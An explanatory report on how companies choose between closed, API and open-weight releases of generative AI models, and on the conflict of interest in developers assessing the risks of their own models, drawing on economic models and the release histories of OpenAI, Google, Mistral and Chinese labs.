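# How companies decide to release generative AI models, and conflicts of interest in their own risk assessments

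## What does it mean to release a model, and what is a conflict of interest?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material after training on many examples. The company that builds one decides who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, publish it for anyone to download, or choose something in between. Large developers usually test a new model first for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software, and then judge whether the danger is small enough to release it. The company making this judgement normally stands to gain or lose money by it. AI policy researchers have worked out what different kinds of release give outsiders access to. Most of the vocabulary for conflicts of interest, in which people judge matters they have a stake in, comes from medicine and accounting, which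 have much longer experience with them.

### What a download hands over

A generative AI model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights, which a company can keep or give away. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples well. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that turn a given input into an output. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model without anything more from the company.

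A customer who uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, never receives a copy of the weights. The model runs on the developer's servers, and only its answers are sent back. The developer can log or refuse requests, cap their number, replace the model with a newer version, or close the account. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, within limits the developers set.

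Someone who downloads the weights escapes all of these controls. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who run a model on their own hardware can keep sensitive data private, keep the same version for as long as they like, and fine-tune it without limits, and that nobody can easily monitor them. This privacy is useful both to a hospital with confidential records and to a fraudster.

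People often call these downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It therefore also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release may contain the weights and little else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked in August 2026 supplied the data information the definition requires. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, rejects any single scale from open to closed, because a company can publish the weights, withhold the data and document the rest well or badly. That is fair, but the weights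 matter most for questions of danger, because they let an outsider run and alter the model.

### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual way to classify release options, with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Irene Solaiman is head of global policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

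At the fully closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system. Current examples are hard to name because outsiders may not know that these systems exist. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked the public models of December 2026 and cautioned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A staged release widens access step by step. According to Solaiman, the developer uses the time between steps to watch for misuse and study possible harms. The release of Mistral Large 4 looked similar from the outside. Mistral previewed the model in October 2026, heard from early testers in governments and companies, and published the weights three weeks later. But the work Stanciuc describes during those weeks was further training guided by customer feedback, which raised the model's score on a coding test from 28% to 41%. Such a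 pause can serve the product as well as safety, and outsiders who see only the dates cannot tell which purpose it served.

With hosted access, the developer runs the model and people use it through a web page or an app, as with ChatGPT. API access lets customers build the model into their own software while the weights stay with the developer. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way, including Claude Fable 5.2, the top closed model in Raschka's ranking. Many companies offer the same model both ways.

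Downloadable models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose weights became public on November 4, 2026. A fully open release also includes all the model's other components. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code for a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate matter. A company can gate an app, an API or a download. A restricted release, which gives a model only to vetted organisations, is a strict form of gating. Gating works much better when the developer keeps the weights, because it can then cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Anyone who receives the weights can pass them on. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked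 after 12 days.

The six levels describe what a company makes available, but Solaiman and colleagues argued in 2025 that an available model can still be hard to use. They divide the obstacles into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (whether a non-expert can operate the model) and utility (whether, for example, it handles the user's language). By their estimate, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, even in compressed form, and twelve for the full-precision model at its maximum input length. The chips alone would therefore cost $200,000 to $300,000. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 still needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips.

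ChatGPT is the reverse case: its weights are secret, but anyone who can type can use its interface. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman said that an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck that January had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Her point was that the interface is easy to use, not that the model had any special fault.

Hardware costs provide only limited protection against misuse, though. Users can rent chips by the hour, and developers often publish smaller models trained to imitate the large one, some of which run on a personal computer. Cost also excludes people with small budgets whether or not they intend harm.

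### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

A developer that regrets publishing a model can take down its own copy, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made, which work as well as the original. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that there is no "undo" function. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update, and users who want the unsafe version have every reason to refuse one.

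Closed release is reversible by comparison, at least in principle. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce or block access when they discover malicious use. To do so, they have to notice the misuse and be willing to turn away customers. A company can also open a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. An assessment made before an open-weight release therefore has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including against methods of altering models that nobody has invented yet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers cannot see the copying and modification that happen after a model is downloaded.

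### From a test score to a decision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, Mistral Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, in which a model must find, trigger and then fix real memory-handling flaws in open-source programs. That score does not measure harm. A company also needs a risk assessment, which is a judgement of how much harm a release could cause. This judgement depends on facts that the test does not supply, such as who would use the model to attack rather than to defend, what they could do without it, and whether the safeguards would hold up.

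The company then decides whether to release the model, weighing the risk against its other aims, from scientific benefit to gaining customers. It can assess a risk honestly and still choose to accept it, or assess it poorly and reach a sensible decision by luck. Separating these steps helps locate an error, because financial interests can influence any of them. The Mistral score is a small example. Mistral presented its model as the strongest open one for cyber defence, so a result that a risk assessor would have to examine for signs of danger was also a selling point.

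Assessors measure risk against different starting points, and confusing them causes much needless argument. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. For a hosted model, those safeguards include filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove many protections, so an honest estimate of residual risk for an open-weight model assumes that such protections reduce risk only a little.

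Marginal risk is the change in risk that a release causes, compared with what people can already do using other models and tools. A release can also reduce risk, since defenders get the model too. On the cyber test above, a rival model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, also scored 79%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76%, so by that one measure Mistral's model added little. The idea is sound, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus behind it, but its application is less settled. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, and a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further.

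The estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline chosen. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a closed model had reached the same overall score 64 days earlier, by Raschka's count. Publication may still have added risk, because the closed model was monitored and could be shut off. The baseline also changes as each published model joins the alternatives against which the next developer compares its own. A series of releases can therefore add a lot of risk in total even if each adds little.

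### A conflict of interest is a situation

In medical ethics, the term "conflict of interest" describes a person's circumstances, whereas in everyday speech it is close to an accusation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition in 1993, quoted in Spevick (2003), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. The 2009 definition from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, requires only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

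A conflict therefore exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The committee says that finding a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not about the professional in it. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, and they include promotion and recognition as well as money. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more. A secondary interest may also influence people without their noticing, so a sincere denial doesn't show that they were unaffected.

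People subject to conflict-of-interest rules often object that others should look at their motives or the quality of their decisions instead of their finances. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish motives, especially those of institutions. Most people affected by the decisions lack the knowledge to judge them, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. That delay is a more serious problem with published weights, which can't be recalled, than in most of medicine, where a regulator can at least take a drug off the market.

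The concept of a conflict of interest is harder to apply to AI companies than to doctors, who accept the patient's welfare as their primary interest when they take up the role. For a company, the primary interest is better defined by the task. A company that publishes a judgement about public danger invites the public to rely on it as an assessment of danger, so revenue is a secondary interest in that task, regardless of the company's articles of association. A sceptic could object that a company owes its owners a return, so profit is its primary interest and there is no conflict, but that duty does not change what the public was invited to rely on.

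Not every hard choice about release is a conflict of interest. A developer torn between helping outside researchers and preventing misuse has two aims that could each reasonably take priority. The committee calls this a conflict of obligation, and it would exist even if nobody made money from the release.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have had to turn the same concern into testable rules for auditors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, requires auditors to be independent of their clients "in both fact and appearance". An auditor is independent in fact if they can judge impartially, and in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would conclude that they can. The SEC's *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022) gives four warning signs: the auditor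 shares or opposes the client's interests, checks their own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or serves as the client's advocate. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), calls the problem of checking one's own work the "self-review threat".

An AI company that assesses its own model shows most of these signs. Its safety team is not independent by the auditors' standard, however able and honest its members are. Bookkeepers in any company are not independent either, but this causes little alarm because an outside auditor checks their work.

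The two halves of the standard guard against bias, which makes an assessment wrong, and loss of credibility, which makes it useless to others even when it is right. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, observes that conflicts can undermine trust in research even without evidence that its quality has suffered. The SEC made a parallel point about audits in 2020, saying that investors have less confidence in an auditor's report when they do not perceive the auditor as independent. A company could in principle remove all bias from its testing and still fail to persuade anyone. It could also hire an assessor who looks independent but is not, which is worse because readers then scrutinize the assessment less.

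The conflict of interest in AI is plain because the same organisation builds the model, measures how dangerous it is, decides whether to release it, and collects the revenue if it does.

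## What does a company gain or lose by publishing a model's weights?

Whether a company gains from publishing a model's weights depends mostly on what else it sells. A leading AI model takes a very large investment to build, and publishing the weights lets others, including competitors, use it for little or nothing. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which released its Llama models under a fairly permissive licence despite a reported $60 billion to $65 billion of capital spending on AI. Foster calls this "strategic market openness", in which a firm opens up a valuable component to serve its wider goals.

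### The returns

One commercial reason to give a model away is to sell a complement, which is a product people need alongside it, as printer owners need ink. Anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips, so the chip designer Nvidia gains when good models are free. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, want to depend on it less. This gives Nvidia a defensive reason to support open models, whose users could in time become its main buyers.

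The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* says Nvidia is perhaps the only company that can afford to give its models away, because it earns the money back on AI systems. That seems too strong, since a cloud company can earn it back by renting out computers, as Alibaba does. A chip company isn't certain to gain either. The Decoder mentions a report that DeepSeek trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips, which could draw customers to Huawei's hardware instead of Nvidia's.

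The complement can also be an advertising business. A social network that uses AI to choose posts and place advertisements makes its money from users' attention, and it loses little of that when other firms run the same model. Foster similarly distinguishes OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, from Meta, which also uses AI as a tool for other goals.

Outsiders may improve a published model at their own expense. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, though the count doesn't show how many of them improved Alibaba's products. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) matched publication records with data from GitHub, where programmers share code, and found a significant increase in research activity among language-model researchers after Meta released the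 first LLaMA.

A model becomes a standard if enough outsiders build on it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that "open-source software often becomes an industry standard", and that Meta can then fit new inventions into its products more easily. Google had already gained this way from TensorFlow, its free software library for building AI systems. TensorFlow works especially well with Google's chips, so it brought customers to Google's cloud.

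Free models also push down the prices that rivals can charge. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure", which would be welcome given how much companies spend on AI. Replit buys AI, so it gains when the price falls. A company that uses AI heavily and also competes with AI sellers benefits both from cheaper AI and from the lower prices its rivals can charge.

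The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. Engineers can show published work to their peers, and a reputation for openness may attract researchers who want to do the same. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) include a general reputational benefit in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, but they assume its size and do not measure it.

### The losses, and what a company can still charge for

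The most direct loss is API revenue. Once the weights are public, customers can run the model themselves or pay another host, which has no training costs to recover. The developer saves money on servers when users leave, but a company with a profitable API loses more than it saves.

Competitors can also study the model, fine-tune it, or use its outputs to train their own, a technique called distillation. The company loses control over how the model is used. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes this, even though it is an industry letter in favour of open weights. The loss of control is partly a commercial problem, because a scandal involving an altered copy may still be associated with the original model's name.

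A company can still earn money from a model after publishing its weights. Alibaba charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud, and IBM does the same with its Granite models. Customers pay because running a large model themselves is expensive and difficult, and because big providers have made their systems more efficient than a small firm could. But other companies can sell the same service. Amazon, for example, earns money by hosting models that DeepSeek and Meta paid to train.

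Licence terms can protect some of a developer's income. According to Foster, Meta's Llama licence was free for companies with fewer than 700 million users and barred them from training other language models on Llama's outputs. Alibaba's terms for Qwen1.5 were similar, with a limit of 100 million users. Such limits restrict the few rivals large enough to matter but affect almost no other customers. They are fairly weak, because a developer can enforce them only after someone has broken them. Other releases, such as Mistral 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any use.

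Some companies publish only a smaller or older model. As of August 2025, Google and OpenAI both offered lightweight open versions of their main models. Foster compares these to the free tier of a paid service, with users trying the small model and then paying for the better one.

In July 2026, after reports that the US government might ban Chinese open models, the letter Microsoft hosts made the case for keeping open weights available. More than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3. They included chip companies, cloud providers and many firms that build products on other companies' models, all of which profit when models are cheap. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a company statement, saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and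 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Commercial interest explains OpenAI's position less well, since it also sells access but signed the letter. Forlini suggests it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

### A theory of when to open and when to restrict

Openness makes it easier for a developer's customers to build products on its model now, but it may also make it easier for them to move to a rival later. Xu and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, use a two-period mathematical model to work out what a profit-seeking developer would do.

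The economic model has three companies. The incumbent sells access to an AI model. The deployer, for example the maker of a coding assistant, adapts that AI model into a product for its own users. The entrant arrives in the second period with a competing AI model.

In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η₁. Openness covers weights, documentation, tools, licence terms and anything else that makes the model cheaper to adapt. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. This costs cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is a constant cost factor, so greater openness makes effort cheaper. More effort makes a better product, so people use it more and the incumbent collects more fees.

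As they work, the deployer's engineers also learn where the incumbent's model fails and how best to instruct it, and much of this knowledge is useless with another company's model. The number k measures how much this experience lowers the cost of continuing to use the same model.

In the second period the entrant offers its model at the low fee. Under the paper's assumptions the incumbent has to match that fee, and both developers choose full openness because no further competitor is coming. The two offers then differ only in how cheaply the deployer can adapt the model. If the deployer stays with the incumbent, its own experience makes adaptation cheaper by a factor of 1 + kQ₁. If it switches, it can reuse the tools and configurations the incumbent published in the first period, which makes adaptation cheaper by a factor of 1 + η₁. The deployer therefore stays if kQ₁ is at least as large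 as η₁.

The incumbent can meet this condition by being less open, or by charging less so that the deployer uses the model more and learns more. Its best choice is always one of three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table shows them for one of the paper's examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5.

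| Strategy | Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | switches to the entrant |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | stays |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | stays |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by being very secretive, which would reduce use of its model today. At k = 0.1, it earns 7.8 over the two periods from Harvest and 6.8 from Defend, so it chooses Harvest. It opens its model fully, charges the high fee while it can, and accepts losing the deployer.

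At k = 0.2, Defend overtakes Harvest, 7.9 to 7.8. It is now worth keeping the deployer as a customer, and the incumbent does so by withholding material that would help the entrant. Openness drops from 1.5 to about a third when the strategy changes. As learning gets stronger still, experience ties the deployer more closely to the incumbent, so the incumbent can be slightly more open.

By k = 0.25, a low fee earns the most, 9.0 compared with 8.6 for Defend. Cheap access leads to heavy use, which builds so much experience that the incumbent can be quite open without losing its customer. Changing only the strength of learning has therefore made openness fall and then rise again.

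### How a rule requiring openness can backfire

If a government required the incumbent to be fully open from the start, the entrant would become so attractive that the incumbent could not keep the deployer, at least within the range that Xu and colleagues study. An incumbent that would otherwise have chosen Dominate, charging a low fee to build loyalty, would then have no reason to keep the fee low, so it would raise the fee and harvest instead.

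At k = 0.26 in the same illustrative case, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's effort in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Effort in the second period increases slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare (the companies' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

In this example, the trap appears only in a narrow range, from a k of about 0.257 to 0.267, the highest value the paper considers. At k = 0.25 the same rule raises welfare by about 6%, and it always helps when the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Defend. The trap can also disappear if deployers can carry over part of their experience to a new model. The result is therefore a weak argument against openness rules in general, though it does show why it is important to ask how prices will respond to one.

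The theory also assumes that the deployer keeps paying the incumbent's fee in the first period even when the incumbent is fully open. In practice, the deployer could download the weights and run the model itself, or pay a cheaper host. The theory therefore fits a company that controls the hosting of its model better than one whose weights are available everywhere. It also assumes that the rival AI models are about equally capable. Xu and colleagues propose measuring k by comparing teams with different amounts of experience on the same new task, but the values above are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

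### Two other theories of openness

*Open Sourcing GPTs* looks at the company's own products instead of its customers' loyalty. A company that opens its model gives up immediate API sales so that outsiders can help improve the model faster. A small firm stays closed because it needs the revenue and has few applications that could use the improved model. A firm that dominates the applications also stays closed, because it has enough resources of its own that outside help hardly matters. The firms most likely to publish are in between, with enough applications to profit from improvements but not so many that they can do without the help. The paper also reports that large technology companies are 20% more likely than other for-profit organisations to open a model, other things being equal. This fits the argument that openness at first rises with the number of applications a firm has, but it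 doesn't test the prediction that openness declines again among the most dominant firms.

Qiu and colleagues include a regulator in their economic model. A general-purpose developer chooses how open to make its AI model, and a specialist firm then improves it for a particular use. The two firms bargain over how to divide the revenue, but the more open the AI model is, the less of its share the developer can collect. The regulator decides how open an AI model must be to count as open, and sets a penalty for falling short. In practice, the penalty may be extra paperwork. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, so compliance costs more for a closed model.

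The developer will make its model open enough to meet the threshold only if the penalty is at least as large as its net loss from doing so. That loss is the revenue share it gives up plus the cost of preparing an open release, minus the reputational return and the running costs that move to users, all multiplied by the threshold. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and nobody gains. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer may not release the model at all.

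When a rule does work, its effect depends on how good the AI model was initially. If the model was weak, openness lets the specialist improve it a lot, and both companies can benefit. If it was strong, the rule mainly moves money from the developer to the specialist. Even without a rule, developers in this theory tend to close their models as the models get better, because a strong model sells well without outside help.

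According to the three theories, a company may stop publishing its weights because it has built a better model (Qiu and colleagues), has found customers worth keeping (Xu and colleagues) or no longer needs outside help (*Open Sourcing GPTs*). These reasons are all commercial, and none involves new evidence that the model is dangerous.

### Two companies weigh the same release

In an example with invented figures, two imaginary companies have trained identical models and must decide whether to publish the weights. One earns $100 billion a year from advertising and only $50 million from its API. The other earns $2 billion a year from its API and has no other large business. Both would keep selling API access whatever they decide.

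| Effect of publishing | Advertising company | API seller |
|---|---|---|
| Lost API revenue | −40 | −900 |
| Outside improvements to its own products | +200 | +100 |
| Cheaper AI services bought from others | +80 | 0 |
| Reputation and recruitment | +30 | +30 |
| Help to competitors | −50 | −150 |
| Preparing the release | −20 | −20 |
| **Total** | **+200** | **−940** |

The advertising company publishes its model's weights because its largest gain requires outside improvements to raise its advertising revenue by only 0.2%. The API seller does not publish because it would lose far too much revenue. It would still keep more than half, since many customers would continue to pay it for hosting.

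What a company gains or loses by publishing can change even if the model doesn't. If the advertising company built an API business large enough that publishing would cost it more than $240 million in lost sales, it would stop publishing too. An outsider might think the company had become more cautious.

The money at stake also affects the people who assess the model's dangers. An assessor at the advertising company who concludes that the weights are too dangerous to publish is opposing a release worth $200 million a year to the company. The same conclusion costs the API seller nothing and gives it a respectable reason to keep the weights private, which it already wanted to do. The API seller has a conflict of interest when an assessor doubts that even the hosted version is safe, because that finding threatens the full $2 billion.

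### Harm to people outside the deal

The table has no row for people the model harms. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists call this an external cost, or negative externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, observe that those who generate AI's social harms are generally not the ones who experience them.

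Suppose publishing the weights adds a 1% chance each year of attacks that cost their victims $30 billion. The expected harm is $300 million a year, which is more than the advertising company's gain of $200 million. Unless other people benefit by more than $100 million a year, publishing makes the world worse off, but the company still profits from it.

The omission can also lead a company to withhold a model that would be worth publishing overall. Researchers, small businesses and ordinary users may gain a great deal from a free model, but the developer collects little of that value. In the API seller's case, if they gained $2 billion a year, that would exceed the $300 million of harm and the company's own $940 million loss combined, but the company would still refuse to publish. Commercial incentives can therefore produce too much openness or too little, depending on the business and on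 how dangerous the model is.

None of the three theories includes harm to third parties, so a finding in these papers that more openness raises welfare does not show that it is safe. Xu and colleagues define welfare as the profits of the developers and the deployer plus the benefit to users, and they say that a full evaluation of policy would also have to count safety. Qiu and colleagues count safety only as the developer's cost of managing risk before an open release, and they also note that a regulator must consider the risks of more capable models.

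The missing cost also affects how carefully a company tests its model. Testing costs money and delays revenue, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know they avoided an attack. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concludes that AI companies will probably spend too little on preventing such harms. It adds that a very large harm may exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. In the example above, a start-up worth $5 billion could lose at most $5 billion compensating the victims. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 million, one sixth of the expected harm.

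Legal liability would still make the company pay for some of the harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that developers who could be liable for foreseeable harm have strong incentives to assess risks thoroughly and take precautions, although courts have yet to settle how existing rules apply to published weights. Victims may also struggle to prove their claims, because they would have to connect an attack to a model that others have copied and altered.

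Faivre and Cen consider taxes as another way to make companies pay for the harm they cause. A tax has to be based on something measurable. Utilities already meter the electricity a data centre uses, but nobody can measure what people do with model weights they have downloaded.

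## Which release choices have the main developers made since 2019?

Since 2019, OpenAI has gone from publishing its language models' weights to keeping them private, then back to publishing some. Google keeps the weights of its main models private and publishes those of smaller ones. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of models close to their best, and Anthropic publishes no weights. Most of these companies explained their choices at the time, and OpenAI's reasons changed as its competitors changed.

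### What OpenAI's founders planned

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company for betraying its founding agreement.

VentureBeat quotes a fuller text of the email, in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He also argued for sharing less later, because published research could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system if AI began to improve very suddenly. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. One founder's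 email is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the exchange shows that some of OpenAI's leaders expected to become less open years before they had a product to protect.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to fear that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to gain time for a public discussion.

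Over the next nine months OpenAI published four versions, each larger than the last.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers can experiment with a much smaller model |
| May | 355 million | The misuse risk is well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Outside partners are studying misuse, and more than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
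| November | 1.5 billion | The text is only slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and there is no strong evidence of misuse |

Irene Solaiman, then at OpenAI, was lead author on the follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), and later devised the six levels of access. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no one carrying it out. Most of them showed little technical understanding, and the report attributed their interest to press coverage of GPT-2's launch.

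Two of OpenAI's partners also tested GPT-2. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use on its own. In August, OpenAI had suggested that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

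The tests therefore showed that misuse was possible and hard to detect, while the monitoring found none. The monitoring is limited evidence that no misuse occurred, because OpenAI could not watch people use downloaded copies and said it could not be aware of all threats. By November the delay was also protecting very little, because others had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule mainly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

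Opinion at the time was mixed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to set them.

### GPT-3 and the move to an API

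In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much more capable model than GPT-2, only through an API, at first to a limited group of testers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that sales would help to pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. The third was control over misuse, since the company could approve customers, review their applications before launch and cut them off for spam or harassment.

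In a March 2024 submission to the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, OpenAI (2024) retold this history with the first and third reasons but left out the second. As evidence for the third, it described how OpenAI and Microsoft had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and shut them out. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The case is good evidence that a closed developer can stop the abusers it catches, but it can't show how many the developer missed.

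### OpenAI publishes weights again

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step. On 31 January, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights. Altman replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone at the company agreed and a new strategy was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), left out both qualifications.

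Two months later OpenAI announced that it would publish a model after all. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the decision to customer demand in a statement that Willison (2025) also quotes. He said start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) much the same, and added that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying fully closed as its lead shrank.

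On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Before releasing the models, OpenAI tested what they could do if someone fine-tuned them for harm. The larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes it as nearly equal to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller paid models.

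Two days after publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, its best model at the time, but kept the weights private. The research group Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 on its index of overall ability and gpt-oss-120b at 141. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and its 2026 successor, GPT-5.5.

By then OpenAI was also making a political argument. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) calls AI models "a form of soft power" and says that the country whose models spread most widely will shape global standards. In 2020 the company had said that an API felt "inherently safer" because nobody can adjust access to a published model. Nobody could do so in 2025 either, but the competition, customers' demands and OpenAI's confidence that it could test for the worst case had changed.

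### Google's two families, and Mistral's changes of course

Google releases its open-weight models as Gemma and its closed models as Gemini. It launched Gemma in February 2024, about two months after the first Gemini models. Google said it had built Gemma from the same research and technology as Gemini, and presented it as the latest of its many contributions to open research. The two families have remained separate. Epoch AI's data list Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, as available only through an API, and Gemma 4 31B, from that April, as open-weight. A model with 31 billion parameters is small enough to run on one powerful workstation, so it suits people who want to run AI themselves and takes few customers from Gemini.

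Mistral let people download its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and said that it wanted to offer an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. Five months later it sold the much stronger Mistral Large only as a hosted service. In 2026 it again let people download a flagship model, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4.

### Why Chinese developers publish so much

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published models that compete with the leading closed models, and Alibaba publishes much of its Qwen family.

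One possible explanation for publishing model weights is a shortage of computing power, which US export controls on advanced chips make worse. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and within three days stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. It still planned to publish the weights by July 27. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that this made practical sense because other companies could run K3 on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could. A company that is already turning customers away also loses little revenue when they go to another host. But Moonshot had already published Kimi K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, so the July shortage did not start the practice. The explanation fits Alibaba less well because it has a large cloud business to run its models on.

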